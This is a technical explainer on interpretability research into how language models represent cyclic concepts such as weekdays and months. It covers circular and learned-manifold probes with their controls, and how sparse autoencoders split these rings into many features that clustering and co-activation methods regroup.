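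Five components are too many for this test. If all five vary between days, the average R² over the 360 orders is exactly 5/6, whichever way the components point, so the R² for calendar order can't be much higher than average. Another order may even match or beat it. In the worked example, the top five components contain all of the once-around and twice-around waves, so the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday also fits perfectly. With two components, only calendar order fits perfectly, and the average over all orders drops to 33%. Leaving out a day also separates the two orders, even with five components, because a probe fitted to the shuffled order places the missing day on the wrong side of the circle.

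One control is to train the probe on words with random labels. Hewitt and Liang, who introduced this task, define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned the random labels with 71.2% accuracy, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 reduced its accuracy on the random labels to 64.0% and lowered its accuracy on the real labels by only 0.2 points.

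Their comparison of layers suggests that accuracy alone can mislead when tracking a ring through a model. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second layer had higher selectivity, 31.4. Word identity may be easier to read in the first layer, which would make memorising easier. A circular probe could likewise do well in early layers because "Monday" is easy to recognise there, whether or not the representations of the days are in order.

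*Information-Theoretic Probing* objects that control tasks are artificial, since a lookup table solves them and real language is more ambiguous. This objection is reasonable for grammar, where the same word can be a noun or a verb, but weaker for days, because a circular probe's target is one fixed label per word. Assigning the seven circle points to days at random is the same as shuffling the order of the days, so the number of components matters here too.

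A probe that has found the model's representation of the day should also work on different sentences and in neighbouring layers. Štefánik and colleagues tested this with numbers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes fitted on natural text also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes fitted on the artificial prompts did poorly on natural text. Probes fitted on one layer worked well on most others, except the first and the last.

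This may not carry over to circular probes fitted on 49 near-identical prompts. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic measure of text similarity and found an average of 0.96 among the day prompts of Engels and colleagues, compared with 0.82 among its own prompts about dates. Engels and colleagues also found that a circular probe from layer 8 of Mistral 7B had almost no effect when they used it to change the day at layer 6, which suggests that some of what the probe learned was specific to its layer.

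Applying a probe to new sentences tests whether it depends on the wording or the layer. It doesn't rule out memorised labels, since the same seven words occur in both sets of sentences. Leaving whole days out of the training data tests whether the representations encode the order of the days, and a convincing result needs both tests.

### Learning the curve instead of assuming it

Even a circular probe that passes all these checks was only ever looking for a circle. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, proposes a probe that learns its targets from the data. The underlying model is

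x = φ(z) + η

where z is the value of the concept, such as a date, φ(z) is what that value contributes to the activation, and η is everything else in the text. As z changes, φ(z) traces out a curve, which one can write as

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

Each u is a direction in activation space, and each f is an ordinary function of the value. For a flat, round ring, d is 2 and the functions are a cosine and a sine. A circular probe fixes those two functions in advance, whereas Modell's method estimates them.

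The method finds a function f, weights w and an offset b that minimise (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)², summed over all examples. The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise f = 0 would fit perfectly but be useless. The method then finds the next-best function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Finally, it regresses the activations on each function to obtain the directions u. Modell proves that this recovers φ with unlimited data if z and η are independent. With real data, the functions are splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, and the method penalises large weights and sharp bends. For fixed penalties, the problem reduces to finding the eigenvectors of a matrix.

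The independence assumption may not hold for days of the week. Texts that mention Saturday are more often about leisure than texts that mention Tuesday, so a probe fitted to the day would also partly fit this difference in topic.

Modell tested the method on Llama 2 7B, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books and the coordinates of 17,381 places in the United States. For release dates, the most predictable function was close to the year itself, so a plain linear probe would have found it too. The later functions added detail. Rotated to make them easier to interpret, they roughly separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, with a test R² between 0.34 and 0.44. For places, the best function was more predictable than latitude or longitude, and some rotated functions single out individual states. Adding points from the learned time curve to the activations also shifted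 the release years the model gave, most strongly around layers 8 and 14.

None of these concepts is cyclic. Applied to a real ring of days, the method should return a cosine and a sine as its two most predictable functions without anyone having specified them, which would be stronger evidence than a good circular fit. But Modell estimates that the method needs tens of thousands of examples for the largest models, and suggests first reducing the activations with principal components if there are fewer. With 49 prompts, good fits would again be too easy to get.

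### Comparing candidate shapes

The method of Tiblias and colleagues, supervised multi-dimensional scaling, needs less data because it only chooses among shapes that the experimenter proposes. Each shape is a rule for how far apart two labels should be. For a circle, with labels scaled so that a full cycle runs from 0 to 1 and δ is the difference between two labels, the distance is the length of the chord:

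d = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ))

For neighbouring days, δ = 1/7 and d = 0.87. The other rules describe a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, a circle with distances counted in steps, and clusters at equal distances from each other.

The method first assigns each label a point so that the distances between points follow the chosen rule. It then fits a linear map from activations to those points, with a small penalty on large weights. Tiblias and colleagues note that this is a linear probe with different targets. For the circle rule, the targets are the circle coordinates up to a rotation, so the method amounts to a circular probe with a weight penalty in place of the five components. The stress, S, is the sum of squared differences between predicted and intended distances on held-out activations, divided by the sum of squared intended distances. Tiblias and colleagues report −log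 S, so higher is better.

Their prompts describe three people who did something on different dates and ask, for example, who did it first. In almost all the models they tested, which had 2 to 70 billion parameters, the circle fitted dates best. A logarithmic line fitted durations best, but the durations in the prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically, which may explain the fit. When the question asked who did something in a particular season, at the end of the prompt the same dates formed clusters instead of a circle. This suggests that the model rearranges dates to suit the question, and that its representation of dates may not have a single shape.

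For dates in Llama-3.2-3B, the circle (2.27) scored only slightly higher than the semicircle (2.15) and the line (1.85). With repeated cross-validation, the best shape for most tasks was not clearly better than the next few. Tiblias and colleagues then resampled the data 500 times and found that the best shape was statistically distinct for nearly every task. But resampling reuses the same activations, so it can make a small gap look certain without adding evidence that the gap would hold on new prompts.

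They also ran a control with shuffled labels. For dates, the circle's score fell from 1.93 to 1.00 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 2.93 to 0.86 in Qwen2.5-3B. For times of day, measured at the end of the prompt, the circle was again the best shape in both models, but its score fell only from 1.21 to 0.99 and from 1.04 to 0.98. The circle therefore fit the real times only slightly better than shuffled ones, which was not clear from comparing the shapes alone.

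The control probably can't detect memorisation. If they shuffled the labels from prompt to prompt, as their description suggests, the same month gets a different label each time, so a probe fails whether or not it memorises. On the real labels, a probe that memorised one arbitrary point for each month and ignored the day would explain 98% of the circle target for dates. It could learn a semicircle almost as easily, which may be one reason the scores are so close. A stricter control would swap the months consistently, so that every date in March gets the label of the same date in October, or leave out whole months.

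Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that their method tests proposed shapes but doesn't discover new ones. As with the other probes, someone must also decide in advance to look for dates or weekdays, and label them.

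## How a sparse autoencoder splits a circle into many features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so it can find concepts that nobody was looking for. But because each SAE feature has a single fixed direction, the SAE splits the ring of days into several features, each active on only part of the ring, which researchers call tiling.

### Building a circle from rays

If every direction dᵢ has length 1, SAE training minimises the average of

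½‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

over many activations x. (This leaves out the constant offset, and the ½ only rescales λ.) The second term, known as the L1 penalty, is proportional to the total strength. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise shrink the penalty for free, by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

Suppose a point lies on a circle of radius 1 and only one feature can be active at a time. If the nearest feature direction is at an angle φ from the point, the best strength for that feature is cos φ, which leaves an error of sin φ. With N evenly spaced directions, the worst points lie halfway between two neighbours, at an angle of π/N from each, so the worst error is sin(π/N). Keeping this error to at most 0.1 takes 32 directions, and keeping it to at most 0.01 takes 315.

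With two active features, three directions at 120 degrees to each other can rebuild every point exactly. (Two directions can't, because non-negative strengths only reach the wedge between them.) If only accuracy mattered, an SAE could stop at three. But the penalty depends on the total strength. Let g = 2π/N be the angle between neighbouring directions. A point at an angle φ from one neighbour and g − φ from the other needs strengths of sin(g − φ)/sin g and sin φ/sin g, which add up to

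cos(φ − g/2) / cos(g/2)

The total strength is 1 for a point that lies on one of the N directions, and it peaks at 1/cos(π/N) for a point halfway between two neighbouring directions. With three directions, reconstructing the halfway point requires both neighbours at strength 1, for a total of 2, because they point 120 degrees apart and partly cancel. With seven directions, the peak is only 1.11.

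| Evenly spaced directions | Worst error, one active | Highest total strength, two active | Average total strength, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.866 | 2.000 | 1.654 |
| 4 | 0.707 | 1.414 | 1.273 |
| 7 | 0.434 | 1.110 | 1.073 |
| 12 | 0.259 | 1.035 | 1.023 |
| 32 | 0.098 | 1.005 | 1.003 |

The total strength can't fall below 1, because vectors of length 1 can't add up to another vector of length 1 if their strengths sum to less than 1. Every extra direction brings the average total closer to 1, so adding one always lowers the L1 penalty, though by less each time. With N directions, the average exceeds 1 by an amount roughly proportional to 1/N².

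Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1-penalized SAEs on points from such a circle. With 4, 8 and 24 features, each feature fired on its own arc. The loss kept falling slowly as they added features, and levelled off only after there were dozens of them.

Michaud and colleagues are concerned that the features used for the ring could have represented other concepts. With λ = 0.1, giving a feature to a concept that has none cuts the loss from 0.5 to 0.095 whenever the concept appears at strength 1. Going from 7 to 12 directions on the ring lowers the loss by about 0.004 whenever a point on the ring appears, which is less than 0.001 per added feature. Adding features to the ring would therefore lower the average loss more only if the ring came up several hundred times as often as the other concept. Differences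 that large are common in text, where a few concepts are very frequent and most are rare. In one of their simulations, a single common concept of this kind took up so many features that an SAE with 100 million features discovered only 3 million concepts. They don't know whether real SAEs behave this way.

One experiment suggests that real SAEs may not tile a circle with features that each cover a narrow arc. When the points also varied in their distance from zero, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs didn't tile and the loss levelled off early. This may be because the encoder switches a feature on when a weighted sum of the activation's numbers passes a threshold, and no single threshold gives a feature the same narrow arc at every radius. If a feature fires within 30 degrees of its direction at radius 1, it fires within 64 degrees at radius 2 and never fires at radius 0.5. Varying radii may be more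 realistic than a fixed one, because days vary in intensity, which makes the rings that Engels and colleagues recovered closer to cones than circles.

The days of the week also differ from a circle because they have only seven values. If the activations sit exactly at seven points, seven directions, one pointing at each, reach the floor of 1, and an eighth doesn't help. Scatter around each point could justify a few more directions, but only 4% of the variance was within days in the plane that Gupta and colleagues studied. Real SAEs use more than the roughly seven features this reasoning implies for the ring.

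### What the mathematics guarantees

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove two general results about splitting. The first generalises the count of 32 directions. Suppose a concept's activations have length t and lie in a d-dimensional subspace, and the SAE can spend only k active features on it at a time, with k smaller than d. To keep every error below ε, the SAE then needs at least

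N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions, where C doesn't depend on ε. For a flat ring with one active feature, d is 2, k is 1 and the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the bound. This is the same growth as in sin(π/N). (The theorem allows negative strengths, so one direction serves two opposite arcs, and 16 directions would do instead of 32.) In six dimensions with one active feature, the exponent is 5, and halving the error multiplies the bound by 32. Once k reaches d, however, d directions are enough, at least if strengths can be negative.

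The theorem assumes that the concept's values fill some patch of the sphere in their subspace. A continuous flat circle meets this assumption because any arc of it is such a patch. Seven separate points don't fill a patch, and neither does a ring that bends through six dimensions, because the ring is still only a curve. The steep exponents therefore don't apply to days and months.

The condition that k is smaller than d is also hard to meet in practice. For a flat ring, d is 2, so only one feature could be active. The Mistral 7B SAE that Engels and colleagues trained has 285 active features on an average token, and three of them could represent the day. The bound therefore doesn't seem to make splitting unavoidable for a ring in a real SAE.

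The second result is that the L1 penalty can favour splitting even when it is avoidable. Suppose the dictionary already contains d perpendicular directions that span the concept's subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that when λ is smaller than t/√d, adding any other direction from that subspace, except the opposite of an existing one, strictly lowers the average loss.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose there are two perpendicular directions, λ = 0.1, and the input is the point (0.707, 0.707), halfway between them. Both strengths are best set to 0.607, because the penalty reduces each by λ. The remaining error is (0.1, 0.1), which has length 0.141 and points halfway between the two directions. If we add a third direction along that diagonal, raising its strength by a small amount s lowers the error term by about 0.141s and raises the penalty by only 0.1s, so the loss falls. The best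 solution uses the new direction alone, at strength 0.9, and cuts the loss at this point from 0.131 to 0.095. The loss falls less at other points in the quadrant, and it doesn't rise in the other quadrants because the new feature can stay at zero there.

A related theorem covers a dictionary with a fixed number of features, some of which are exact copies of others. Rotating one copy by even a tiny angle towards the diagonal lowers the loss, and training can follow this decrease to turn duplicates into distinct features.

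These proofs allow negative strengths, which a real SAE doesn't. This difference is minor, because the argument still holds if the opposite of each direction is added to the dictionary. The proofs are limited more by their assumptions that activations are spread evenly over the whole sphere and that strengths are optimal for every activation. A trained encoder only approximates the optimal strengths, and its fixed thresholds may have stopped the tiling in the varying-radius experiment. The seven days are isolated points, so they don't satisfy the even-spread assumption. More than two or three directions can still work better for them, but the argument gives no reason to add more once each day has its own direction.

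The proofs also don't cover TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty and instead keep the k largest strengths on each token and set the rest to zero. The evidence on these is experimental. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SAEs with 256 features on a synthetic circle with a little noise. The TopK version kept four features active per point, more than the three that a circle needs, but its features still tiled the circle, each firing on one region.

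In a larger experiment, TopK split concepts much less. The activations mixed four concepts at a time from a pool of 256, whose dimensions ranged from 1 to 16. With 64 active features, the SAE used about two features per dimension: 2.0 for a one-dimensional concept, 8.1 for a four-dimensional one and 31.8 for a sixteen-dimensional one. With 32 active features, the four-dimensional concepts still used about 8, but the sixteen-dimensional ones used 647, and the SAE explained only 47% of their variance. Four concepts sharing 32 active features get 8 each on average, which is half of what a sixteen-dimensional concept needs. The covering bound describes this kind of shortage. A ring has only two dimensions, so it needs far fewer than 8 active features.

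The ratio of two features per dimension may partly reflect the size of the dictionary, which had 4,096 features for roughly 2,000 dimensions of concepts. For the synthetic circle, the SAE had far more features than it needed, and it used them all to tile the circle. How finely a TopK SAE splits a circle may therefore depend mainly on how many spare features it has.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

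Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curved shape such as a ring:

- In compact capture, a small fixed group of features rebuilds the whole shape, and the group is no larger than the dimension of the subspace that contains it.
- In shattering, each feature fires on its own patch, and the patches barely overlap.
- In dilution, several features fire at each point, the sets of active features overlap from point to point, and no small group is enough.

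The definition of compact capture is slightly too strict for a flat ring centred on zero. It allows only two features, but capturing the ring with non-negative strengths takes at least three.

They also prove that good reconstruction implies capture under certain conditions. The dictionary must contain k directions that span the shape's subspace, and no two directions in the dictionary may overlap by more than 1/(2k − 1). For a flat ring, k is 2, so all pairs of directions must be more than 70 degrees apart. If seven directions are evenly spaced around the ring, neighboring ones are only 51 degrees apart. The theorem therefore can't apply to an SAE that has already tiled the ring, although a guarantee would be most useful in that case.

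To see when each regime occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They placed each shape at a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space, added four shapes together for each activation, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 features. They varied k, the number of active features, from 3 to 25. For each shape, they picked the few features whose directions best covered it and measured how much of the shape those features alone could rebuild.

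This score peaked at a k of about 4. With fewer active features, the SAE shattered the shapes across unrelated groups of features. With many more, redundant features fired at every point and individual features lost their specificity, a problem called dilution. A k of 4 is surprisingly low, since it leaves one active feature for each shape and most of the shapes need at least two. A second measure, based on which features fire together, separated the shapes most cleanly at a k of about 8 to 16. That range is easier to explain, because four of these shapes have between ten and eleven dimensions in total on average. By either measure, the best k depends on how many dimensions are in use at once, which nobody knows for a real model.

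The test on a real model used layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and five SAE designs. The standard design uses the L1 penalty. JumpReLU zeroes every feature strength below a learned threshold. TopK keeps a fixed number of features per token, and BatchTopK keeps that number on average over a batch of tokens. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so that a small set of features must give a usable reconstruction on its own. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and most sparsity settings targeted 64 to 256 active features per token. The analysis included only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

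None of the designs achieved compact capture. As features were added to the reconstruction of a shape, the explained variance kept growing well after the number of features passed the dimension of the shape's subspace, then levelled off. In the paper's account of dilution, the number of features involved is often more than ten times that dimension. For a ring in two or three dimensions, this would mean more than 20 or 30 features. But the reported curve averages over all designs and over shapes as different as the line of temperatures and the helix of years, so it doesn't give a figure for the days.

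Researchers sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space that contains the days-of-the-week ring in Llama's activations, ran each point through an SAE, and recorded the most active feature. The space divided into regions dominated by different features, including features selective for each day. In TopK SAEs, the borders between regions follow angles, whereas in SAEs with an L1 penalty they are closer to straight cuts. This fits the way the encoders work. If a TopK encoder has no offsets, making an activation longer doesn't change the ranking of feature strengths, so a feature can keep the same wedge at every radius, while the fixed threshold in an L1 SAE produces a straight border. TopK SAEs may therefore be able to tile a cone-shaped ring where SAEs with an L1 penalty struggle.

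These maps show only the strongest feature at each point. They omit the weaker features that fire alongside it, which account for the dilution, so an SAE looks more like a clean set of day detectors than it is. The features for calendar years overlap in a more complicated way. Most of the SAEs learned some features for the last digit, which fire on one year in every ten, and others for the decade, so each year activates both types.

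Different SAEs also learn different individual features. Bhalla and colleagues found only weak matches between the directions learned by different designs, but strong matches between the SAEs' responses to activations from one shape. Tiling would produce this pattern on a continuous circle, because rotating all seven directions by the same angle leaves the average loss unchanged. One training run can therefore put a border where another puts the middle of a feature's arc. For the days, the seven clusters of activations probably fix the directions more firmly.

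### Seventy-seven features for twelve months

Dalili and Mahdavi counted the features that respond to one ring, the months of the year, in the 65,536-feature SAE that Engels and colleagues had trained on layer 8 of Mistral 7B. They included a feature if it fired on at least 20% of the occurrences of at least one month's name and on fewer than 1% of other tokens, and 77 features met both criteria.

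They then identified, at each point around the ring, the active feature that contributed most in that point's direction. Twelve different features ranked first somewhere on the ring, but the count alone doesn't establish that each corresponds to a different month. These twelve account for only 28% of the total strength of the 77 features on month names, and the other 65 account for the rest.

The selection rule admits any feature that is specific to month names, however little it adds to the reconstruction, so we can't conclude that the ring itself takes 77 features. For example, one feature might respond to "March" in a date at the top of a news story and another to "March" in a citation. Both would count, even if the difference between them has nothing to do with the time of year. The rule also leaves out features that fire on more than 1% of other tokens, some of which may help rebuild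 the ring. The results suggest that at least a dozen features matter for the ring, although three could rebuild it in its plane, and that several dozen more respond to month names.

Other concepts in the same SAE seem to be less fragmented. Dalili and Mahdavi linked every pair of feature directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 and examined the resulting clusters of more than three features. For each cluster, they divided the number of features by the number of principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance. The median ratio was 1.67, and a similar analysis of a GPT-2 SAE gave 2.18. Twelve evenly spaced directions in a plane would have a ratio of 6, and seven would have a ratio of 3.5, so a flat ring split into that many features would be unusual. However, a bent ring would have a lower ratio, and the method misses concepts split among nearly perpendicular features.

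### Ten features for a hundred and fifty counts

The same pattern appears for a quantity that doesn't wrap around, the number of characters already in a line of text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking this number. They looked at the features of a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers.

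Ten of those features cover the character counts from 1 to 150. Each one rises and falls smoothly over a range of counts, and for most counts two are active. On the last word of one example, the two active features fire at roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters, so together they narrow the count further than either does alone. The ranges get wider as the line gets longer. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular spot.

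To see what the features were reconstructing, they averaged the activations for each of the 150 counts. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance between these averages, and in those six dimensions the averages formed a twisting curve. The reconstruction from the ten features followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. We would expect this if the reconstruction combines feature directions two at a time, as on the circle.

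Ten features for six dimensions is a modest excess, close to the typical ratio in the Mistral SAE. With 150 values to cover, the dictionary could have split the quantity more finely. The model's limited precision may be one reason it didn't. A probe trained to predict the exact count was off by about five characters, so features much narrower than that would have little to distinguish. Gurnee and colleagues also saw some features split further by text width, with different features covering the same count in narrow and wide columns. Similar splitting by context could explain some of the 65 extra month features in Mistral.

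"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" calls this fragmentation a "complexity tax", because explaining the mechanism in terms of features takes many small parts and interactions, while the curve describes it with one object. The features were still useful for discovering the mechanism. The paper reports that an earlier attempt with only probes and patching had made little progress because it probed for the wrong quantities.

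### What a single feature can mean

Suppose an SAE has a feature that points at Tuesday on the ring. If its arc reaches the neighbouring days, it responds equally to Monday and Wednesday, so a weak reading doesn't show which side of Tuesday the activation is on. A weak reading could also come from a text that mentions Tuesday only faintly. Telling these cases apart requires the other features on the ring, because no single feature holds the position in the week.

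A linear probe doesn't have this problem, because it can return both circle coordinates. Similarly, a linear probe with a single output predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, while each of the ten features covers only part of the line. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the probe's success doesn't mean the model stores the count along one direction.

This affects what people see when they browse an SAE's features, which they usually do one at a time, with a short label for each. Goodfire's post *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives an example from the temperature scale. A feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at the cold end, and another labelled for extreme heat fires at the hot end. Both labels are accurate, but neither indicates that its feature is part of a scale.

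The labels also can't be used to distinguish a ring from a one-hot code. If a model gave each day its own perpendicular direction, an SAE would probably find a Monday feature, a Tuesday feature and so on, just as it would for a tiled ring. The directions for Tuesday and Wednesday have an inner product of 0 in a one-hot code and 0.62 on a flat, evenly spaced ring. A list of day features is therefore not evidence of a ring without a comparison of their directions or joint reconstructions.

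Changing one day to another also requires editing more than one feature. Turning down the Tuesday feature moves the activation towards zero, which weakens the representation of Tuesday without shifting it towards Wednesday. Adding the Wednesday direction at full strength while leaving Tuesday in place gives a vector that points halfway between the two days and is 1.8 times as long as either. Moving the activation from Tuesday to Wednesday on a tiled ring means lowering one feature, raising the other, and adjusting any weaker features that overlap with them. The experimenter first has to find out which of the SAE's tens of thousands of features belong to the ring, either by grouping them after training or, as Dalili and Mahdavi propose, by training an SAE whose units are whole subspaces.

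## Putting the circle back together from sparse autoencoder features

In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (Apollo Research, 2024), Jake Mendel argued that a model's activations can't be fully described by a list of features and the rule that each activation is a weighted sum of a few of them. This would be true even if the SAE rebuilt every activation exactly and gave every feature a short, accurate label. Mendel's test of an explanation is whether someone else could use it to build a working substitute for the activations. Someone with only the list and the rule would have to choose a direction for each feature, and random, nearly perpendicular directions would fit. The substitute would have a Monday feature and a Tuesday feature, but the days would be in no order. Mendel considers the order of the days the interesting discovery, rather than the fact that their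 directions are similar or share a subspace.

Sending the SAE's decoder matrix along with the list would supply the directions. Mendel rejects this as an explanation because nobody understands the matrix any better than the model's own weights. But the matrix does contain the order of the days, and someone who had the seven day features could recover it by comparing 21 pairs of directions. Finding those seven features is harder, because a dictionary of 65,536 features has more than two billion pairs.

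### Clustering the decoder directions

Engels and colleagues search for such groups without labels, in three steps:

1. Compare the decoder directions by cosine similarity and put similar ones in the same cluster.
2. Run many activations through the SAE. For each one, keep the strengths of the features in one cluster, set all other strengths to zero, and decode. Skip activations where no feature in the cluster is active.
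3. Apply principal component analysis to these partial reconstructions and look for a shape.

For a cluster C, the partial reconstruction is the usual decoder sum restricted to C:

x̂_C = Σ fᵢdᵢ, for i in C

The clustering method for Mistral 7B links each feature to the two features with the most similar directions, deletes links with a cosine below 0.5, and treats each connected set as a cluster. On a flat ring with seven evenly spaced directions, the cosine is 0.62 between neighbouring days, −0.22 between days two apart, and −0.90 between days three apart. Only the links between neighbours survive, but they form a chain around the week, so Monday and Thursday end up in the same cluster even though they point in nearly opposite directions.

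The chain breaks if the SAE splits the ring into too few directions. With N evenly spaced directions, neighbours have a cosine of cos(2π/N), which reaches the 0.5 needed to link them only when N is at least 6. Three directions are enough to rebuild a flat ring, but their cosines are −0.5, so the method would not group them. A direction shared by all the days, like the intensity direction, raises the cosines and lets the method work with fewer directions. If the shared part is as large as the ring part, the cosine between neighbours on the seven-day ring rises from 0.62 to 0.81.

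Engels and colleagues first tried the approach on artificial data, with two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space and an SAE with 64 features. Clustering sorted the features by plane and recovered both circles almost exactly. This was an easy test, because only one circle was active at a time and they set the number of clusters to two.

For GPT-2, they used an existing SAE with about 25,000 features at layer 7. They divided the features into 1,000 clusters using spectral clustering, which sorts items by similarity into a preset number of groups. They inspected about 500 clusters by eye and found rings for the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, the linking method gave about 2,700 clusters at layer 8. They inspected about 2,000 of these and found the days and months again, but nothing else that was clearly a multi-dimensional representation.

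Someone who looks at several planes has a small chance of seeing the days of the week in order by luck. Seeing the months in order is much stronger evidence, because twelve months have far more possible orders than seven days. The Mistral clusters also place some related words sensibly, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

The result depends on the similarity threshold. If it is too low, nearly all features merge into one cluster, and if it is too high, each feature forms its own cluster. Engels and colleagues found a fairly wide range in between where the days cluster still appears, and changing the number of links per feature made little difference.

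### From a cluster to the SAE plane

In Mistral's days cluster, the first principal component tracks intensity, while the second and third contain the ring and define the SAE plane. Since these two components are directions in activation space, an experimenter can project any activation onto them, whether or not it has passed through the SAE.

Engels and colleagues did this with the layer 8 activations from their weekday sums, and the days formed a clear circle, so the circle doesn't exist only in the SAE's reconstructions. They then fitted a circular probe inside the plane to learn which angle corresponds to which day. This is the only step that needs labels, apart from recognising the cluster as days. The probe also has two inputs instead of five, so it is much less likely to fit by chance.

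Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of plotting a group of SAE features, using three features each for days and colours. Projecting whole activations onto the span of the decoder directions showed the shape more faithfully than partial reconstructions did, probably in part because a partial reconstruction loses whatever the encoder misses. However, projection also includes any other concept whose directions overlap with that span.

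### Testing for more than a bundle of lines

A cluster can look two-dimensional and still be reducible, meaning that it splits into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Engels and colleagues measure each kind of split with its own index.

The separability index covers independent parts. For each rotation of a two-dimensional plot, with coordinates a and b, one computes the mutual information I(a; b), which is how many bits knowing one coordinate reveals about the other. The index is the smallest value over all rotations:

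S = min I(a; b)

Place names are the standard example of a low score, with S close to zero if knowing a place's longitude barely helps predict its latitude. For seven equally common days on a perfect ring, the best rotation points one axis at a day. The coordinate along the other axis then identifies the day, and therefore the first coordinate. This gives S = 1.95 bits, so the ring is far from separable.

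The mixture index covers parts that never occur together. It is the largest share of points that a thin band across the plot can contain:

M = max P(|v·f + c| < ε × typical size of v·f + c)

Here f is a point, and the direction v and offset c set the band's angle and position. The typical size is the root mean square, and Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1. Suppose a model represents each dog breed with its own direction, and half the texts are about poodles and half about terriers. A band along the poodle direction contains all the poodle texts, so M is at least 50%. On a ring of seven days, a band can contain at most two days, so M is about 29%.

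This distinction depends on working in a plane. If the ring bends through six dimensions, a flat five-dimensional slice can pass through any six of the seven centroids. The same is true of a one-hot code, so the mixture index M is at least 86% in both cases. In the full space, M therefore can't distinguish a bent ring of seven isolated days from seven unrelated directions.

Engels and colleagues averaged both indices over up to four planes for each GPT-2 cluster, then ranked the clusters by S × (1 − M). Out of 1,000 clusters, the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. When the indices were combined differently, they came 8th, 105th and 12th, so the months' rank depends heavily on the formula.

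The researchers had already found these three clusters by eye, so the ranking only confirmed their discovery. Still, anyone inspecting the clusters in the order of the main ranking would have seen all three within the first 28. Many other high-scoring clusters were hard to interpret, including one for the word "such" and one for the letter "B". Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few clear cases. They may have failed to recognise some, the shapes may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may be few to find. Mendel suspects that people notice circles first because circles are easy to plot and already familiar from small networks that do modular addition.

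### Grouping features by when they fire

Bhalla and colleagues argue that the features of one ring share a pattern in when they fire, and that comparing their decoder directions is the wrong approach. If a few features span the ring compactly, their directions may be nearly perpendicular. If many features tile it, those on different parts of the ring can point in very different directions.

One study tested five similarity measures on SAE features from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using the top three features for each of days, colours and temperature. A good measure should give high similarity within each group of three and low similarity between groups. Cosine similarity and the correlation between feature strengths both failed. The two measures that separated the groups most clearly were conditional co-activation (the probability that one feature fires given that another does) and a measure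 derived from an Ising model.

Physicists developed the Ising model to describe magnets as many small arrows, each pointing up or down and influencing the others. Here, each SAE feature takes the place of an arrow. For every token, the researcher discards the feature strengths and records only sᵢ = +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model assumes that the probability of a whole pattern of active and inactive features is proportional to

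exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The field hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. It is zero if they are independent once the states of all other features are known. With those other states held fixed,

P(both active) × P(neither active) / [P(only i active) × P(only j active)] = e^(4Jᵢⱼ)

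The fields cancel out, so a feature that fires all the time doesn't automatically look related to everything else.

The couplings also separate direct links from indirect ones. Suppose a general date feature often fires with a Monday feature and with a meetings feature. If both of those couplings are 1, the coupling between Monday and meetings is 0, and all fields are 0, then the Monday and meetings features each have a correlation of 0.76 with the date feature and 0.58 with each other. Grouping by raw correlation could therefore link Monday to meetings, while in the Ising model their correlation comes from their shared link to the date feature.

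Bhalla and colleagues fit the model by choosing the fields and couplings that best predict each feature's state from the states of the others, with a penalty against unnecessary couplings. An algorithm then groups strongly coupled features into communities. It ignores whether a coupling is positive or negative, because features that tile a ring may exclude each other and so have negative couplings. Finally, they test whether the feature strengths in each community vary mainly along a few principal components.

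The signs of the couplings between features indicate how the SAE has split the shape. Mostly positive couplings suggest a compact group of features that fire together, while mostly negative ones suggest features that each cover a separate part of the shape. A mixture suggests dilution, which is the usual outcome in real SAEs. Dilution is also the hardest case for the method because the communities of features are less distinct.

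It takes a lot of text to detect that two rare features exclude each other. If a Monday feature and a Tuesday feature each fire on one token in a thousand, they would fire together by chance on only one token in a million. Never seeing them together is therefore weak evidence of exclusion until the sample contains several million tokens.

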